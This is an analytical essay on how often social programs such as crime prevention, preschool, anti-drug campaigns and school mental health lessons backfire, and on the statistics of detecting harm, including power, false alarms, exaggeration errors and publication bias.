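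Psychotherapists usually count harmed patients instead of harmful programs, so their figures are hard to compare with the others. David Barlow's *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (2010) traces the practice to Allen Bergin. In 1966 Bergin re-examined seven studies in which patients in therapy had done no better on average than people without it. He found that most of the untreated people had improved a little, while the patients ranged from marked improvement to marked deterioration. By 1971 he had found 30 studies in which some patients deteriorated more than the comparison groups did.

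A therapy can harm patients in this way without backfiring. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients in therapy improve and 10 get worse, while 40 of 100 people on a waiting list improve and 5 get worse. The therapy helps on average, but unless the difference between 10 and 5 is due to chance, it has made at least five patients worse who would otherwise have been stable or improved. It would count as a success in a tally of average effects, even though a tally of patients would show a rate of harm. That rate isn't simply the 10% who got worse in therapy, because five of those ten would probably have gotten worse on the waiting list too.

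Bergin acknowledged that the groups in the early studies were often badly matched and that many people in the comparison groups found help elsewhere. Barlow adds that researchers at the time had no specific test for whether a difference in spread was larger than chance would produce. Later trials were much better and established that many therapies work, but they mostly reported averages and the percentage of patients who responded. Barlow complains that such results obscure whether treatment harmed some individuals.

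Therapy has a good record in the reviews of programs for offenders when results are counted by program. None of the 57 estimates for cognitive behavioral therapy in Welsh and Rocque's table showed harm. In the Canadian review, the average effect on young offenders' psychological well-being was positive (0.24) in the 26 programs where it was measured, though the worst was −0.19. By Bergin's argument, however, neither result rules out harm to some of the people treated.

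### Online experiments

Technology companies test changes to their products by showing a new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others. Their samples are far larger than those in most trials of social programs. Suppose that 5% of visitors to a website buy something, and a redesign lowers that to 4.9%. A test with a million visitors in each group would detect the loss about 90% of the time, while a trial with a few hundred people per group would almost never detect it.

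With samples that large, most changes that make things worse will show up as significantly worse, so the strict and loose rules give similar answers. Ron Kohavi, who then led Microsoft's testing team, and Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2017 that about a third of the changes Microsoft tested improved the outcome, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse. The earlier figure, that 80% to 90% of trials at Google and Microsoft found no significant effect, probably includes harmful changes as well as neutral ones, since companies tend to report only the share of tests that found an improvement.

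A third is nearly ten times the harmful share in crime prevention, even though engineers at these companies know their products well and get results within weeks. That rate does not apply directly to social programs. Engineers have already tuned a mature product, so a further change has more ways to make it worse than better. A social program more often adds something that people lacked, such as a tutor or a place in treatment. Many of the harms that Microsoft finds are also probably too small for any social trial to detect.

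Still, the comparison suggests that the low rate in crime prevention is partly due to small samples. If researchers could repeat the studies behind Welsh and Rocque's 391 null results with a million people, some of the programs would probably turn out to be slightly harmful and others slightly helpful. The small positive average in the government nudge trials suggests that more would be helpful than harmful.

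### The counts side by side

The shares of harmful programs below are comparable only where they are based on the same rule for what counts as harmful. The looser rules also count programs that had no effect or helped a little, but whose trial results were negative by chance. Those rules leave no separate category for null results.

| Field and source | What counts as harm | Share null | Share harmful |
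|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention, 645 estimates (Welsh and Rocque) | Significantly more offending at the latest follow-up | 61% | 3.4% |
| Prison visits, 7 of those estimates | Same | 71% | 29% |
| Boot camps, 43 | Same | 79% | 12% |
| Drug treatment in prison, 55 | Same | 44% | 7% |
| Drug courts, 154 | Same | 51% | 3% |
| Microsoft product tests (Kohavi and Thomke) | Clearly worse result | About a third | About a third |
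| Youth delinquency, 443 studies (Lipsey) | Program group did worse or the same | Not separated | 36% |
| Young offenders, 176 estimates (Department of Justice Canada) | Any increase in reoffending | Not separated | About a third, if the results follow a bell curve |
| Drug use among young offenders, 11 programs (Department of Justice Canada) | Any increase in drug use | Not separated | 0% |
| School programs, 1,942 estimates (Kraft) | Zero or negative effect on test scores | Not separated | About 25% |
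| Federally funded school trials, 139 of those estimates | Same | Not separated | Just over 40% |

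## How many backfires are missed, and how many are false alarms?

Studies miss far more backfires than they falsely report. Counting only statistically significant harms therefore understates how often programs backfire, while counting every result in the wrong direction overstates it, as long as the average program helps a little. Under plausible assumptions about school programs, about a quarter worsen the outcome they aim to improve, though mostly by very little. In trials of 400 people, only about one in nine of those backfires would produce a statistically significant harm.

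### False alarms

The usual test finds a significant effect in about one of every twenty programs that do nothing, and half of those results point toward harm. Testing 645 such programs would therefore produce about 16 false alarms (645 × 0.025). Welsh and Rocque found 22 harmful results among their 645 estimates of crime prevention. Chance alone would produce 22 or more about one time in eleven, so the total is weak evidence that any of the programs backfired.

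However, many of those programs clearly had an effect, because 232 of the results were desirable and chance would again have produced only about 16. A program that works well is very unlikely to show a significantly harmful result, so if half of the 645 worked well, we should expect only about eight false alarms. The 22 harmful results would then be hard to explain without some real harm or some unfair comparisons between groups.

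False alarms should also be spread evenly across types of program. The 65 estimates for prison visits, boot camps and home visits after domestic violence calls should produce fewer than two false alarms, but they included nine harmful results. The other 580 estimates included 13, and chance could produce up to 14 or 15. Picking out the three worst types after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Welsh and Rocque say they can't rule out chance for types of program with only a few harmful results.

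### A worked example

We can't observe a program's true effect directly, but if we assume how true effects are distributed across programs, we can calculate what studies of those programs would report. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.06 standard deviations, the average for large school trials, and a spread (the standard deviation of the true effects) of 0.10. These are small effects. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* explains that with an effect of 0.06, a random pupil in the program outscores a random pupil outside it 51.7% of the time.

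Suppose also that each study has a standard error of 0.10, about what a trial of 400 people would have. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means above 0.196 or below -0.196.

Call the mean m, the spread t and the standard error e, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then:

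- Share of programs with a true effect below some value c: Φ((c − m) / t)
- Share of studies that report significant harm: Φ((−1.96e − m) / √(t² + e²))
- Share of studies that report significant benefit: 1 − Φ((1.96e − m) / √(t² + e²))

The square root combines the two sources of variation in the estimates, real differences between programs and chance error, into a spread of 0.141. Φ(−0.6), or 27%, of programs truly do harm. About 14% have a true effect below −0.05 and 5% have one below −0.10. Only Φ(−1.81), or 3.5%, of studies report significant harm, while 17% report significant benefit and 80% find no significant effect.

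For every 1,000 programs, the results would be:

| True effect | Significant harm | Null | Significant benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 32 | 240 | 2 | 274 |
| Above zero | 3 | 557 | 166 | 726 |
| Total | 35 | 797 | 168 | 1,000 |

The studies miss 242 of the 274 backfires, and two of the missed ones look like successes. Only about one in ten of the significant harms is a false alarm. Most of the missed backfires are tiny, since half of the 274 have true effects between zero and −0.05. But the studies also detect only 17 of the 55 programs with effects below −0.10.

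Counting every estimate below zero would overstate the number of harmful programs. There would be 336 such estimates, and 142 of them would come from programs that truly help. The count would also miss 81 harmful programs whose estimates happened to be positive. The total is closer than 35 to the true number of harmful programs, but it is a poor guide to which programs do harm.

If each study had 10,000 people instead of 400, the standard error would fall to 0.02. About 17% of studies would then report significant harm and 58% significant benefit. The reported rate of harm would be almost five times as high, even though the programs were the same.

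### Changing the inputs

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. Published estimates of the spread are better, but there are few. *Bayesian Interpretation* (Deke and Finucane, 2022), a training session for evaluators, uses two. The first, from a review of programs to prevent teenage pregnancy, describes effects on sexual behavior. The second, from education research, describes effects on outcomes very close to what a program teaches, such as whether pupils remember the lesson. The table applies the same formulas to both, again with a standard error of 0.10.

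| Assumed true effects | Mean | Spread | Below 0 | Below −0.05 | Below −0.10 | Significant harm | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.06 | 0.10 | 27% | 14% | 5% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Smaller spread | 0.06 | 0.05 | 12% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Larger spread | 0.06 | 0.20 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12.6% | 27% |
| Mean of zero | 0 | 0.10 | 50% | 31% | 16% | 8.3% | 8% |
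| Higher mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Teenage pregnancy programs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 42% | 30% | 19% | 10.5% | 18% |
| Education, closely related outcomes | 0.16 | 0.29 | 29% | 23% | 18% | 12.3% | 45% |

The spread matters most for serious harm. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.20 roughly triples the share of programs with effects below zero, but raises the share below −0.10 from almost nothing to a fifth. A high average effect also doesn't rule out serious harm. The education programs in the last row help much more on average than the teenage pregnancy programs, yet almost as many of them have effects below −0.10.

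For ordinary school programs, we can only estimate the spread of true effects by making an assumption. In the 141 trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis pooled, the confidence intervals had an average width of 0.30 standard deviations and a median width of 0.24, so a typical standard error was between 0.06 and 0.08. If we assume that two thirds of the variation between the trials' results comes from differences in true effects and the rest from chance, the spread is about 0.09 to 0.11. That would put the true effects of roughly 25% to 30% of the programs below zero, so the worked example is realistic for schools on this assumption. The real spread may be smaller, though, because some of the variation between trials has nothing to do with the programs, as Sims, Anders and colleagues point out in *Experimental education research*. For example, some can come from the choice of test.

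There seems to be no published estimate of the spread for crime prevention, but the formulas can be used to estimate it from Welsh and Rocque's count. If every study was equally precise and the true effects follow a bell curve, 36.0% desirable and 3.4% harmful results imply that about 19% of programs have true effects below zero, more than five times the share of significant harms. This rough figure may be too high, because unfair comparisons between groups also spread the estimates out, and the calculation treats that extra spread as real differences between programs.

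### Wrong signs and exaggerated sizes

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two errors that can occur in small studies. A wrong-sign error is a significant result in the opposite direction to the true effect. An exaggeration error is a significant result that is much larger than the true effect. Both become more common as statistical power falls. With 80% power, wrong-sign errors almost never happen and significant estimates are on average only 12% too large. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%.

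Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents had more daughters. Among these parents, 56% of first children were girls, compared with 48% among the others, a statistically significant difference. But other research suggests that real differences in the sex ratio are rarely larger than one percentage point. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from a study of this size would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time and about eight times too large on average. If it were a tenth of a point, the direction would be wrong nearly half the time.

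The same thing can happen with social programs. If a program's true effect is 0.06, a trial of 400 people has a 9% chance of a significant result, and about 6% of such results would show harm. With only 100 people, one in five significant results would show harm, and the average significant estimate would be eight times too large. A single finding of harm from a small trial of a plausible program is therefore quite likely to be wrong.

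Real harms also look bigger than they are. In the worked example, programs with significantly harmful results have an average estimate of −0.25 but an average true effect of about −0.10. Significant benefits are inflated less, with an average estimate of 0.27 and an average true effect of 0.17, because a large benefit is less surprising when the average program helps. So even the famous backfires that were real probably did less damage than their first evaluations suggested.

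Low power is normal in medicine as well. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected 23,747 medical trials and estimated that the median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its treatment's actual effect. A significant result from such a trial would be, on average, about 2.9 times as large as the actual effect. They don't think most researchers planned their trials badly, because trials usually have enough patients to detect the benefit the researchers hoped for, but many treatments have smaller benefits than that.

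School trials do better. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (Sims, Anders and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 English trials whose funder had called the results promising. Using other trials to guess the true effects, the researchers estimated that the results were exaggerated by 52% or more on average but were unlikely to have the wrong sign. In a comment on that paper, Gelman complained that researchers treat a chain of reasoning as if it were as strong as its strongest link. Random assignment makes each trial's estimate unbiased, but selecting the trials with the best results still exaggerates the effects on average.

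All such calculations need a guess at the true effect from outside the study. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest first thinking about how the effect would vary across individuals, then working out a realistic average. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised that Gelman would not use the method in practice after recommending it so firmly to others. Gelman (2016) had already explained in *more on my paper with john carlin on type m and type s errors* that he would prefer not to summarize results by significance at all. That is a fair reason for him, but most counts of failed and harmful programs rely on significance, so type S and type M errors remain relevant to them.

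### Publication bias

Publication bias can make harm look rarer or more common than it is, depending on how researchers and journals react to harmful results. Of the 1,000 studies in the worked example, 168 find a significant benefit and 35 (3.5%) find significant harm. Suppose that journals publish all the significant benefits but only a fifth of the null results. If researchers are embarrassed by the harmful results and bury them all, no published study will report harm. If journals find those results exciting and publish all 35, nearly 10% of published studies will report harm.

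Both reactions seem to happen. Most of the harmful results in Welsh and Rocque's count were in dissertations and unpublished reports, but the most alarming result from the prison-visit trials was published. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common for social programs, so we can't simply correct the counts.

Missing studies also make it harder to estimate the distribution of true effects. If insignificant results go unpublished, the number of published estimates jumps artificially at the threshold for significance. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024), a paper on statistical method, notes that such a jump causes problems for every technique that tries to separate true effects from noise. The safest collections of studies are those in which a funder or agency reports every trial it ran.

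### Harm that appears late or in something nobody measured

The calculations so far assume that a study measures the right outcome at the right time. But effects can change after a short follow-up ends. Welsh and Rocque note that the Nurse-Family Partnership's home-visiting program was followed by less delinquency among the children at age 15, but the result was null by age 19.

A harmful effect could emerge in the same way. Suppose programs' effects after ten years have the same mean and spread as in the worked example, but a correlation of only 0.5 with their effects after one year. Half of the programs that do harm at ten years would then be truly beneficial at one year, so even a very large one-year trial would miss them. The correlation is invented, and hardly any evaluations last long enough to estimate it. Short follow-ups can also exaggerate lasting harm if an early setback fades.

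Evaluators can also miss a backfire by measuring a stand-in for the real goal. Deke and Finucane's two sources suggest that programs shift knowledge and similar outcomes (an average effect of 0.16) much more easily than behavior (0.03). If a program taught teenagers a lot about contraception but left them slightly more likely to become pregnant, an evaluator who only quizzed them would record a success. Something similar happened in the California prison-visit trial, where the visitors' attitudes improved but more of them were later arrested.

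### Is a null result a true zero?

Of the 1,000 studies in the worked example, 797 have null results, and in 240 of those the program actually backfired. An equivalence test can distinguish a program with little or no effect from one whose effect is still uncertain, but not in studies this small. If effects within 0.05 of zero are too small to matter, none of the 797 studies can pass the test, because with 400 people each, their 90% confidence intervals extend 0.16 on either side of the estimate.

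Passing the equivalence test takes a far larger trial. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the trial would need about 4,300 people. To have an 80% chance of passing when the program has no effect, it would need nearly 14,000, and more if it assigned whole schools instead of individuals. If all 1,000 programs had trials of 10,000 people, about 254 results would be null, and 112 of those would pass the test. The other 142 would remain uncertain, but any effects they missed would be small.

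Ruling out a backfire is easier than showing that a program does nothing, because it depends only on the lower end of the interval. A school trial of average precision that finds an average gain of 0.06 has a 90% interval that starts at about −0.07. This result doesn't prove that the program works, but it makes a harm much worse than −0.07 unlikely. Evaluators could report that lower end for every null result without collecting more data.

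Deke and Finucane prefer to combine each result with what is known about similar programs and report the probability that the program helped. In one of their invented examples, a trial of 400 students finds a gain of 0.10 in behavior with a standard error of 0.10. Given the spread of effects for teenage pregnancy programs, there is an 83% chance that the program helped, though many researchers would write that it had no effect. By the same method, the chance that the program had backfired would be about 76% if the estimate had been −0.10. With only 100 students, it would be 56%.

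Better trials would reduce the need for such methods, but Sims and colleagues found no appreciable improvement in precision over time in 119 English school trials published up to 2025. They also report a lower average effect, 0.04, when more precise trials get more weight. In a typical trial, an estimate must be about three times that size to be distinguishable from zero.

### Does the bell curve assume the harm it finds?

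The worked example may have found many backfires because it assumed that effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve with a mean of 0.06 and a spread of 0.10 has 27% of its area below zero, whether or not any real program does harm. The same is true of the 42% for teenage pregnancy programs, because Deke and Finucane say their source also assumed a bell curve.

The objection is a good one. Suppose instead that 70% of programs have no effect, 30% raise outcomes by 0.20, and none backfire. The mean is again 0.06, and the spread is 0.09, almost the same as before. With 400 people per study, 17% of results would be significantly beneficial, also as before. The only visible difference is that 1.8% of studies would report significant harm instead of 3.5%. In a collection of 141 trials, that means two or three harmful results instead of five, a difference too small to tell the two scenarios apart.

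A bell curve can also understate harm. In the worked example, only about one program in 1,000 has a true effect below −0.25, so a few very damaging programs would not fit the curve. Real effects often don't fit a single bell curve. Van Zwet and colleagues needed four, of different widths, to describe their medical trials. In the narrowest, which covered 32% of the trials, true effects were usually smaller than the standard error. In the widest, which covered 7%, they were typically several times the standard error. This suggests that real programs may include both more near-zero effects and more extreme ones than the worked example does. The trials don't show how often treatments do harm, because whether an effect was recorded as positive or negative depended on which treatment the researchers happened to list first.

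Statisticians have methods that assume less. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, which allows for programs with exactly no effect and for rare large effects. But estimating an unknown shape from noisy results takes a great deal of data. *Estimating the True Effect Size Distribution with SIMEX* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and Meta, describes the same difficulty in online experiments, where the noise is usually larger than the spread of true effects and some standard methods are unsuitable. Collections of social trials are much smaller, so we can't learn much from them about the shape of the harmful tail.

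Repeating trials of the same kind of program tests more directly whether the tail is real. A false alarm should disappear when someone repeats the trial, as most exaggerated successes do, while a true backfire should keep producing harmful results. Prison visits are one of the few programs with enough repeated trials to check, and all seven trials that reviewers could combine had estimates on the harmful side of zero.

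## What do programs that backfire have in common?

Repeated trials can show that a kind of program does harm without showing why. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. Troubled young people may encourage one another to misbehave, an official label may change how people see themselves, the program may replace something better, its message may make a bad choice look normal or attractive, or it may lead people to dwell on their distress. Each explanation fits at least one program that seems to have backfired, but the evidence for the explanation is usually weaker than the evidence for the harm. Most programs with the same features do no detectable harm, so the explanations are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting which programs will backfire.

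### Young people who teach one another to misbehave

Deviancy training can begin when a program brings troubled teenagers together. If one boasts about stealing and the others laugh, all of them may become a little more likely to steal. There is good evidence that friends influence each other this way in ordinary life. In *When interventions harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) argued that programs can cause deviancy training too, especially among high-risk young adolescents.

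Their evidence beyond the Cambridge-Somerville summer camps came from the Adolescent Transitions Program, which offered some families a group for parents, some a group for teenagers, and some both. By the end, teenagers who had attended a group reported more smoking than the comparison groups did, and the difference was still significant after three years. A year after the program ended, teachers reported more aggression and rule-breaking among teenagers who had attended a group but whose parents had none. When the parents also had a group, the difference just missed significance.

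Weiss, Caron and colleagues reviewed this evidence in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005) and thought it weak. Parents had reported no significant increase in bad behavior. Breath tests, which are more reliable than asking teenagers whether they smoke, showed a difference in the same direction as the teenagers' answers, but it was not significant. The original researchers had thought of their explanation only after seeing the data. The comparison was also weak, because one comparison group had the program's materials to study at home, which may have helped them, and the researchers had not chosen the other group at random.

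An older trial in a juvenile court fits the theory less well. It randomly assigned young offenders to a volunteer probation officer, group counseling, a volunteer tutor or ordinary probation. Each of the three volunteer programs did significantly worse than ordinary probation on one of four measures of delinquency. Chance would rarely produce three harmful results in twelve comparisons, so the programs probably did some harm. But only the counseling brought offenders together, and it did no worse than the other two. The volunteers had attended only two training meetings, which might explain all three results.

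Weiss and colleagues then compared treatments for aggression and delinquency across 66 studies. If peer groups were harmful, treatments that included them should have had worse results.

| Treatments | Average effect (standard deviations) | Share with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Without a peer group | 0.68 | 12% |
| With a peer group | 0.79 | 8% |
| Groups made up only of delinquent or aggressive 10- to 14-year-olds | 0.52 | 9% (1 of 11) |

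The researchers ran 18 tests of the theory, and 17 gave it no support. They also argued that a weekly session adds little to the influence of friends, with whom teenagers spend about a third of their waking hours.

These results are reassuring about structured group therapy, but they don't show whether less structured programs are safe. Nearly nine in ten of the group treatments used behavioral methods such as social skills training, in which an adult directs the session. Deviancy training should be most likely where adults leave teenagers to talk among themselves, as at a summer camp. Weiss and colleagues also found clear signs that studies with bad results were missing from the published record, for both individual and group treatments.

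### A label that sticks

A second theory is that programs backfire because of the label they attach to people. When a court declares a teenager delinquent, the teenager may start to think of himself as a criminal and behave accordingly. Teachers and employers may also treat him as one, which leaves him with fewer lawful ways to succeed.

The best evidence comes from a Campbell review that Welsh and Rocque left out of their count, *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010). It covers 29 trials with 7,304 young people, who were low-level offenders according to WestEd's *In crime prevention, what is best for young people?* (2012). The trials randomly assigned them to the official justice system or to an alternative, either outright release or a diversion program (a service outside the courts). Almost all the results pointed toward more crime after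 official processing, whether the researchers measured how many people reoffended, how often or how seriously.

Results from the young people's own reports were in the same direction. That matters because the police may watch a teenager with a court record more closely, which would increase recorded offenses even if behavior stayed the same.

The trials give good reason to doubt that prosecuting minor offenders reduces crime, but they don't show that labels explain the result. Going to court also takes time away from school and may introduce a teenager to other offenders. Some of the difference between the groups could also be due to benefits from diversion programs rather than harm from court. Comparing court processing with outright release avoids that last problem, but it still measures the combined effect of everything that happens in court. To isolate the label's effect, researchers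 would need to measure how the teenagers saw themselves, and how others treated them, before they reoffended.

Cambridge-Somerville is weak evidence against the theory, because its results looked bad even though the staff took care not to label the boys as delinquents.

### Replacing something better

A program can backfire without doing anything harmful if it takes people away from something better. Suppose a child learns something useful in a morning at preschool but would have learned more at home with a grandmother. The preschool's net impact on that child is negative, even though an observer in the classroom would see the child learning.

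The main evidence comes from Tennessee's free pre-kindergarten for four-year-olds from poor families. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 children who had applied to 79 sites with too few places, where lotteries decided who got an offer. At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had attended were ahead of those who had not, especially in early literacy. Most of that lead was gone a year later. By third grade they were significantly behind in math and science. By sixth grade they were behind in reading too, and the gaps in all three subjects had grown.

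They also had more disciplinary trouble and slightly worse attendance than the others (97.1% vs. 97.5%), and more of them were in special education (11.7% vs. 8.4%).

The lower test scores are among the best-documented backfires of any social program, because the trial was large and state records still covered about 90% of the children in sixth grade. The other harms are less certain. When the researchers filled in missing data with estimates, the differences in special education and serious misbehavior shrank and were no longer statistically significant, but the gaps in test scores barely changed. Also, most of the pre-kindergarten classes were in elementary schools, so staff had an extra year to identify children for special education, and children tend to stay in it once placed.

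Displacement could explain the scores. Researchers interviewed the parents of 306 children who did not attend and found that 63% of the children had stayed at home with a parent, relative or other caregiver. In a similar lottery in Boston, nearly all the children who missed their first choice went to another preschool, and they did as well in third grade as the children who got their first choice. Displacement might also explain why the famous preschool experiments of earlier decades did so well, since they served very disadvantaged children who had little else to stimulate them.

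But nobody measured what the Tennessee children did at home, or whether it was better for them. A complete explanation also has to account for their early lead. Durkin and colleagues offer several explanations that they call speculative. Preschools concentrate on skills with a ceiling, such as knowing the 26 letters, which other children soon master in kindergarten. Preschools are less good at teaching vocabulary, attention and reasoning, which matter more later. A teacher with 20 four-year-olds must also control their behavior closely, which might give the children less practice in controlling themselves. These ideas are compatible with displacement, since a child who learned letters at preschool may have missed conversation at home. The quality of the children's later schools doesn't explain the result, because it was about the same in both groups.

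### Messages that make a behavior look normal or attractive

Warnings can have what psychologists call a boomerang effect, in which the audience shifts away from the view the message promotes. For example, when an advertisement tells teenagers that drugs are a serious problem among people their age, some conclude that most of their classmates use drugs. Marijuana then seems more normal to them, and they become more willing to try it.

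The US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to the issue brief *The Best Laid Plans*. The official evaluation surveyed young people repeatedly and asked how many of the ads they had seen. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes a government audit of the findings. Overall, seeing more ads had no significant effect on whether young people started using marijuana. But in one round of the survey, those who had seen more ads were more likely to start. The same was true over the whole campaign for some groups, including girls and the youngest teenagers.

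*Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, from Drug Policy Facts, reports that the evaluators thought beliefs about other children's marijuana use might link the campaign to increased drug use. The evidence that it backfired is weak because the campaign ran nationwide, so the evaluators had no randomly assigned control group. Teenagers already curious about drugs may have noticed or remembered more of the advertisements. The evidence that the campaign failed to reduce drug use is considerably stronger than the evidence that it increased use.

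The government later relaunched the campaign as "Above the Influence", which appealed to teenagers' independence and ambitions. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) compared 210 media markets. Eighth-grade girls used less marijuana where the advertisements ran more often, with an odds ratio of 0.67. This result fits the idea that the first campaign's message was the problem, but this study also had no random assignment.

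A trial in Perth, Australia, provides stronger evidence that a warning can backfire, but less evidence about why. To discourage pregnancy, the program sent girls home with an infant simulator, a doll that needs care like a real baby. *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* describes the design. The researchers recruited 57 schools and randomly assigned about half to the program. In those schools, 1,267 girls aged 13 to 15 took part, while 1,567 girls in the other schools had their usual lessons. The researchers then tracked pregnancies through hospital and abortion clinic records, so the results did not depend on the girls' own reports.

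*Improving school climate to improve child and adolescent mental health*, a review of school programs, reports that more teenage pregnancies followed the program. One possible reason is that some girls enjoyed the doll, or the attention it brought them, and so found motherhood more appealing. But the program also included other teaching, and comparing schools chosen by lottery can't show which part had the effect. The two groups also differed in size. If girls were less willing to take part in some schools than in others, the groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

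### Lessons that draw attention to distress

Many schools now teach pupils to notice and manage their emotions. Some researchers worry that a class exercise may prompt an unhappy child to pay more attention to painful thoughts without giving the child enough help to deal with them.

The MYRIAD trial, a large test of such a program, studied mindfulness lessons in British secondary schools. The lessons taught pupils to pay calm, curious attention to their own thoughts and feelings. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) compared ten of these lessons with schools' usual teaching about emotions and relationships. The analysis covered 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, in 84 schools. After a year, the differences in depression, behavior and well-being were all 0.02 standard deviations or less. The confidence intervals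 were narrow enough to rule out an important average benefit or harm.

Pupils who had the lessons did slightly worse on 5 of 28 secondary outcomes, such as hyperactivity and panic. Across both follow-ups, the researchers ran about 60 tests and found six significant differences, all unfavorable. Chance alone would produce about three, counting both favorable and unfavorable ones. Many of the measures overlap, so this is at most suggestive evidence of harm.

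Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, looked for pupils whom the lessons had harmed. As the theory predicts, the lessons raised depression scores among pupils already at high risk of mental health problems, by about 1.5 points (roughly 0.12 standard deviations) after a year. But the researchers called the difference too small to matter clinically, and said their many tests had produced no more statistically significant findings than chance would.

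The harm does not seem to have lasted. Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that the small negative effects had "washed out" after two years. In the larger of two cohorts, pupils who had taken the lessons had slightly better well-being, though the researchers could reach only 42% of that cohort because of the pandemic. They also say there is only weak evidence that such lessons harm pupils by drawing attention to distress.

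WISE Teens, an Australian program, had worse results, but its study had a weaker design. The program taught all pupils skills from dialectical behavior therapy, which therapists developed for people with severe difficulty controlling their emotions. Khazan (2023), in *These Teens Got Therapy. Then They Got Worse*, reports that immediately afterwards, pupils had more depression and anxiety and worse relationships with their parents than the comparison group. Most of these differences faded within months, but six months later pupils still reported worse relationships with their parents. The study had 1,071 participants, but *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (2023) reports that the researchers did not assign them at random. PsyPost's *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school-based mental health programs* notes that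 they also kept no record of who attended the sessions. The US government's Prevention Services Clearinghouse gave the study its lowest rating in *WISE Teens*.

Newer trials in England make it less likely that the harms are just temporary blips. One trial, AWARE, randomly assigned 153 secondary schools, with 12,166 pupils aged 13 and 14, to one of two mental health courses or to their usual practice. Education Business' *Mental health interventions examined in English schools* reports that one course, The Guide, made pupils more willing to seek help after three to six months, but after nine to twelve months they had more emotional difficulties and were less satisfied with their lives. The researchers advised schools not to use the other course, Youth Aware of Mental Health, until someone finds out how to reduce the risk of longer-term harm. Whittaker's *Some mental health schemes actually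 increased emotional difficulties, finds landmark trial* adds that four of the five programs in the wider research project had negative effects on some pupils.

The main aim of The Guide in the trial was to increase help-seeking, according to the research blog The Mental Elf, so the emotional difficulties were, strictly speaking, a side effect. They might also be partly an effect of measurement. A course that teaches pupils to recognize distress could lead them to report more of it without feeling any worse, just as visits to victims of domestic violence may increase calls to the police. Lower life satisfaction is harder to explain this way, but it was also measured from pupils' own answers.

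Researchers disagree about how common such harm is. Guzman-Holst, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Potential harm from school‐based group mental health interventions*, searched for trials of programs based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioral therapy. *Where to next for universal school‐based mental health interventions?* reports that a third of the high-quality studies they found had at least one negative outcome, and that about half of those outcomes were in subgroups. That figure overstates how often the programs do harm, because a trial that measures many outcomes can find a harmful one by chance. If a program had no effect, a trial that measured 28 unrelated outcomes would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one significant harm.

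In *Avoiding erroneous decisions* (2026), Bonell and colleagues accepted that mental health awareness lessons need further study. But they objected to extending the worry to all school programs, many of which show benefits and no sign of harm, because schools might then stop supporting pupils' mental health. A reply the same year, *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, pointed out that a recent favorable review had rated only 9 of its 71 studies as high quality. The large recent trials justify caution about the courses they tested, but they are too few to show that emotional lessons in general do harm.

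### Wrong theory or poor delivery?

When a program disappoints, its supporters often blame poor delivery. Evaluators call this implementation failure, meaning that participants never properly received what the designers intended. In a theory failure, participants received it, but it did not have the expected effect. Poor delivery is a natural explanation for a null result but less so for a backfire, since a program usually has to reach people to harm them.

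The Tennessee results look like a theory failure. The program met nine of ten widely used quality standards, and its immediate gains compared well with those in other states, but the assumption that a head start in early literacy would grow, or at least last, was wrong. Pupils in The Guide at first became more willing to seek help, as its designers wanted, but their emotional difficulties later increased.

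MYRIAD is harder to classify. Pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average, and teachers covered 83% of the material. But pupils hardly practiced at home, averaging about 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, and they did not become noticeably more mindful. Pupils whose mindfulness did improve tended to have better mental health later, so the theory that mindfulness is useful may still be right. The mistake was to expect ten lessons to teach mindfulness to 12-year-olds, many of whom disliked the lessons. Better-trained teachers would not necessarily have fixed that, so it is not clearly a failure of delivery.

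Poor delivery can still do harm when it changes what people receive. The juvenile court volunteers are a possible example, because an untrained counselor may give bad advice instead of none. More training might fix a badly run program if its theory is sound, but if the theory is wrong, delivering the program as designed could do more harm.

### Could anyone have predicted the harm?

Program designers usually write down the steps by which a program should produce its benefits. Chris Bonell and colleagues suggest that they also write a "dark logic" model, which sets out the steps that could lead to harm, and check for each of those steps during the trial. The Perth researchers, for example, could have asked girls whether caring for the doll made them more or less keen to have a baby. If the girls had become keener, the researchers would have had a warning long before any birth records arrived.

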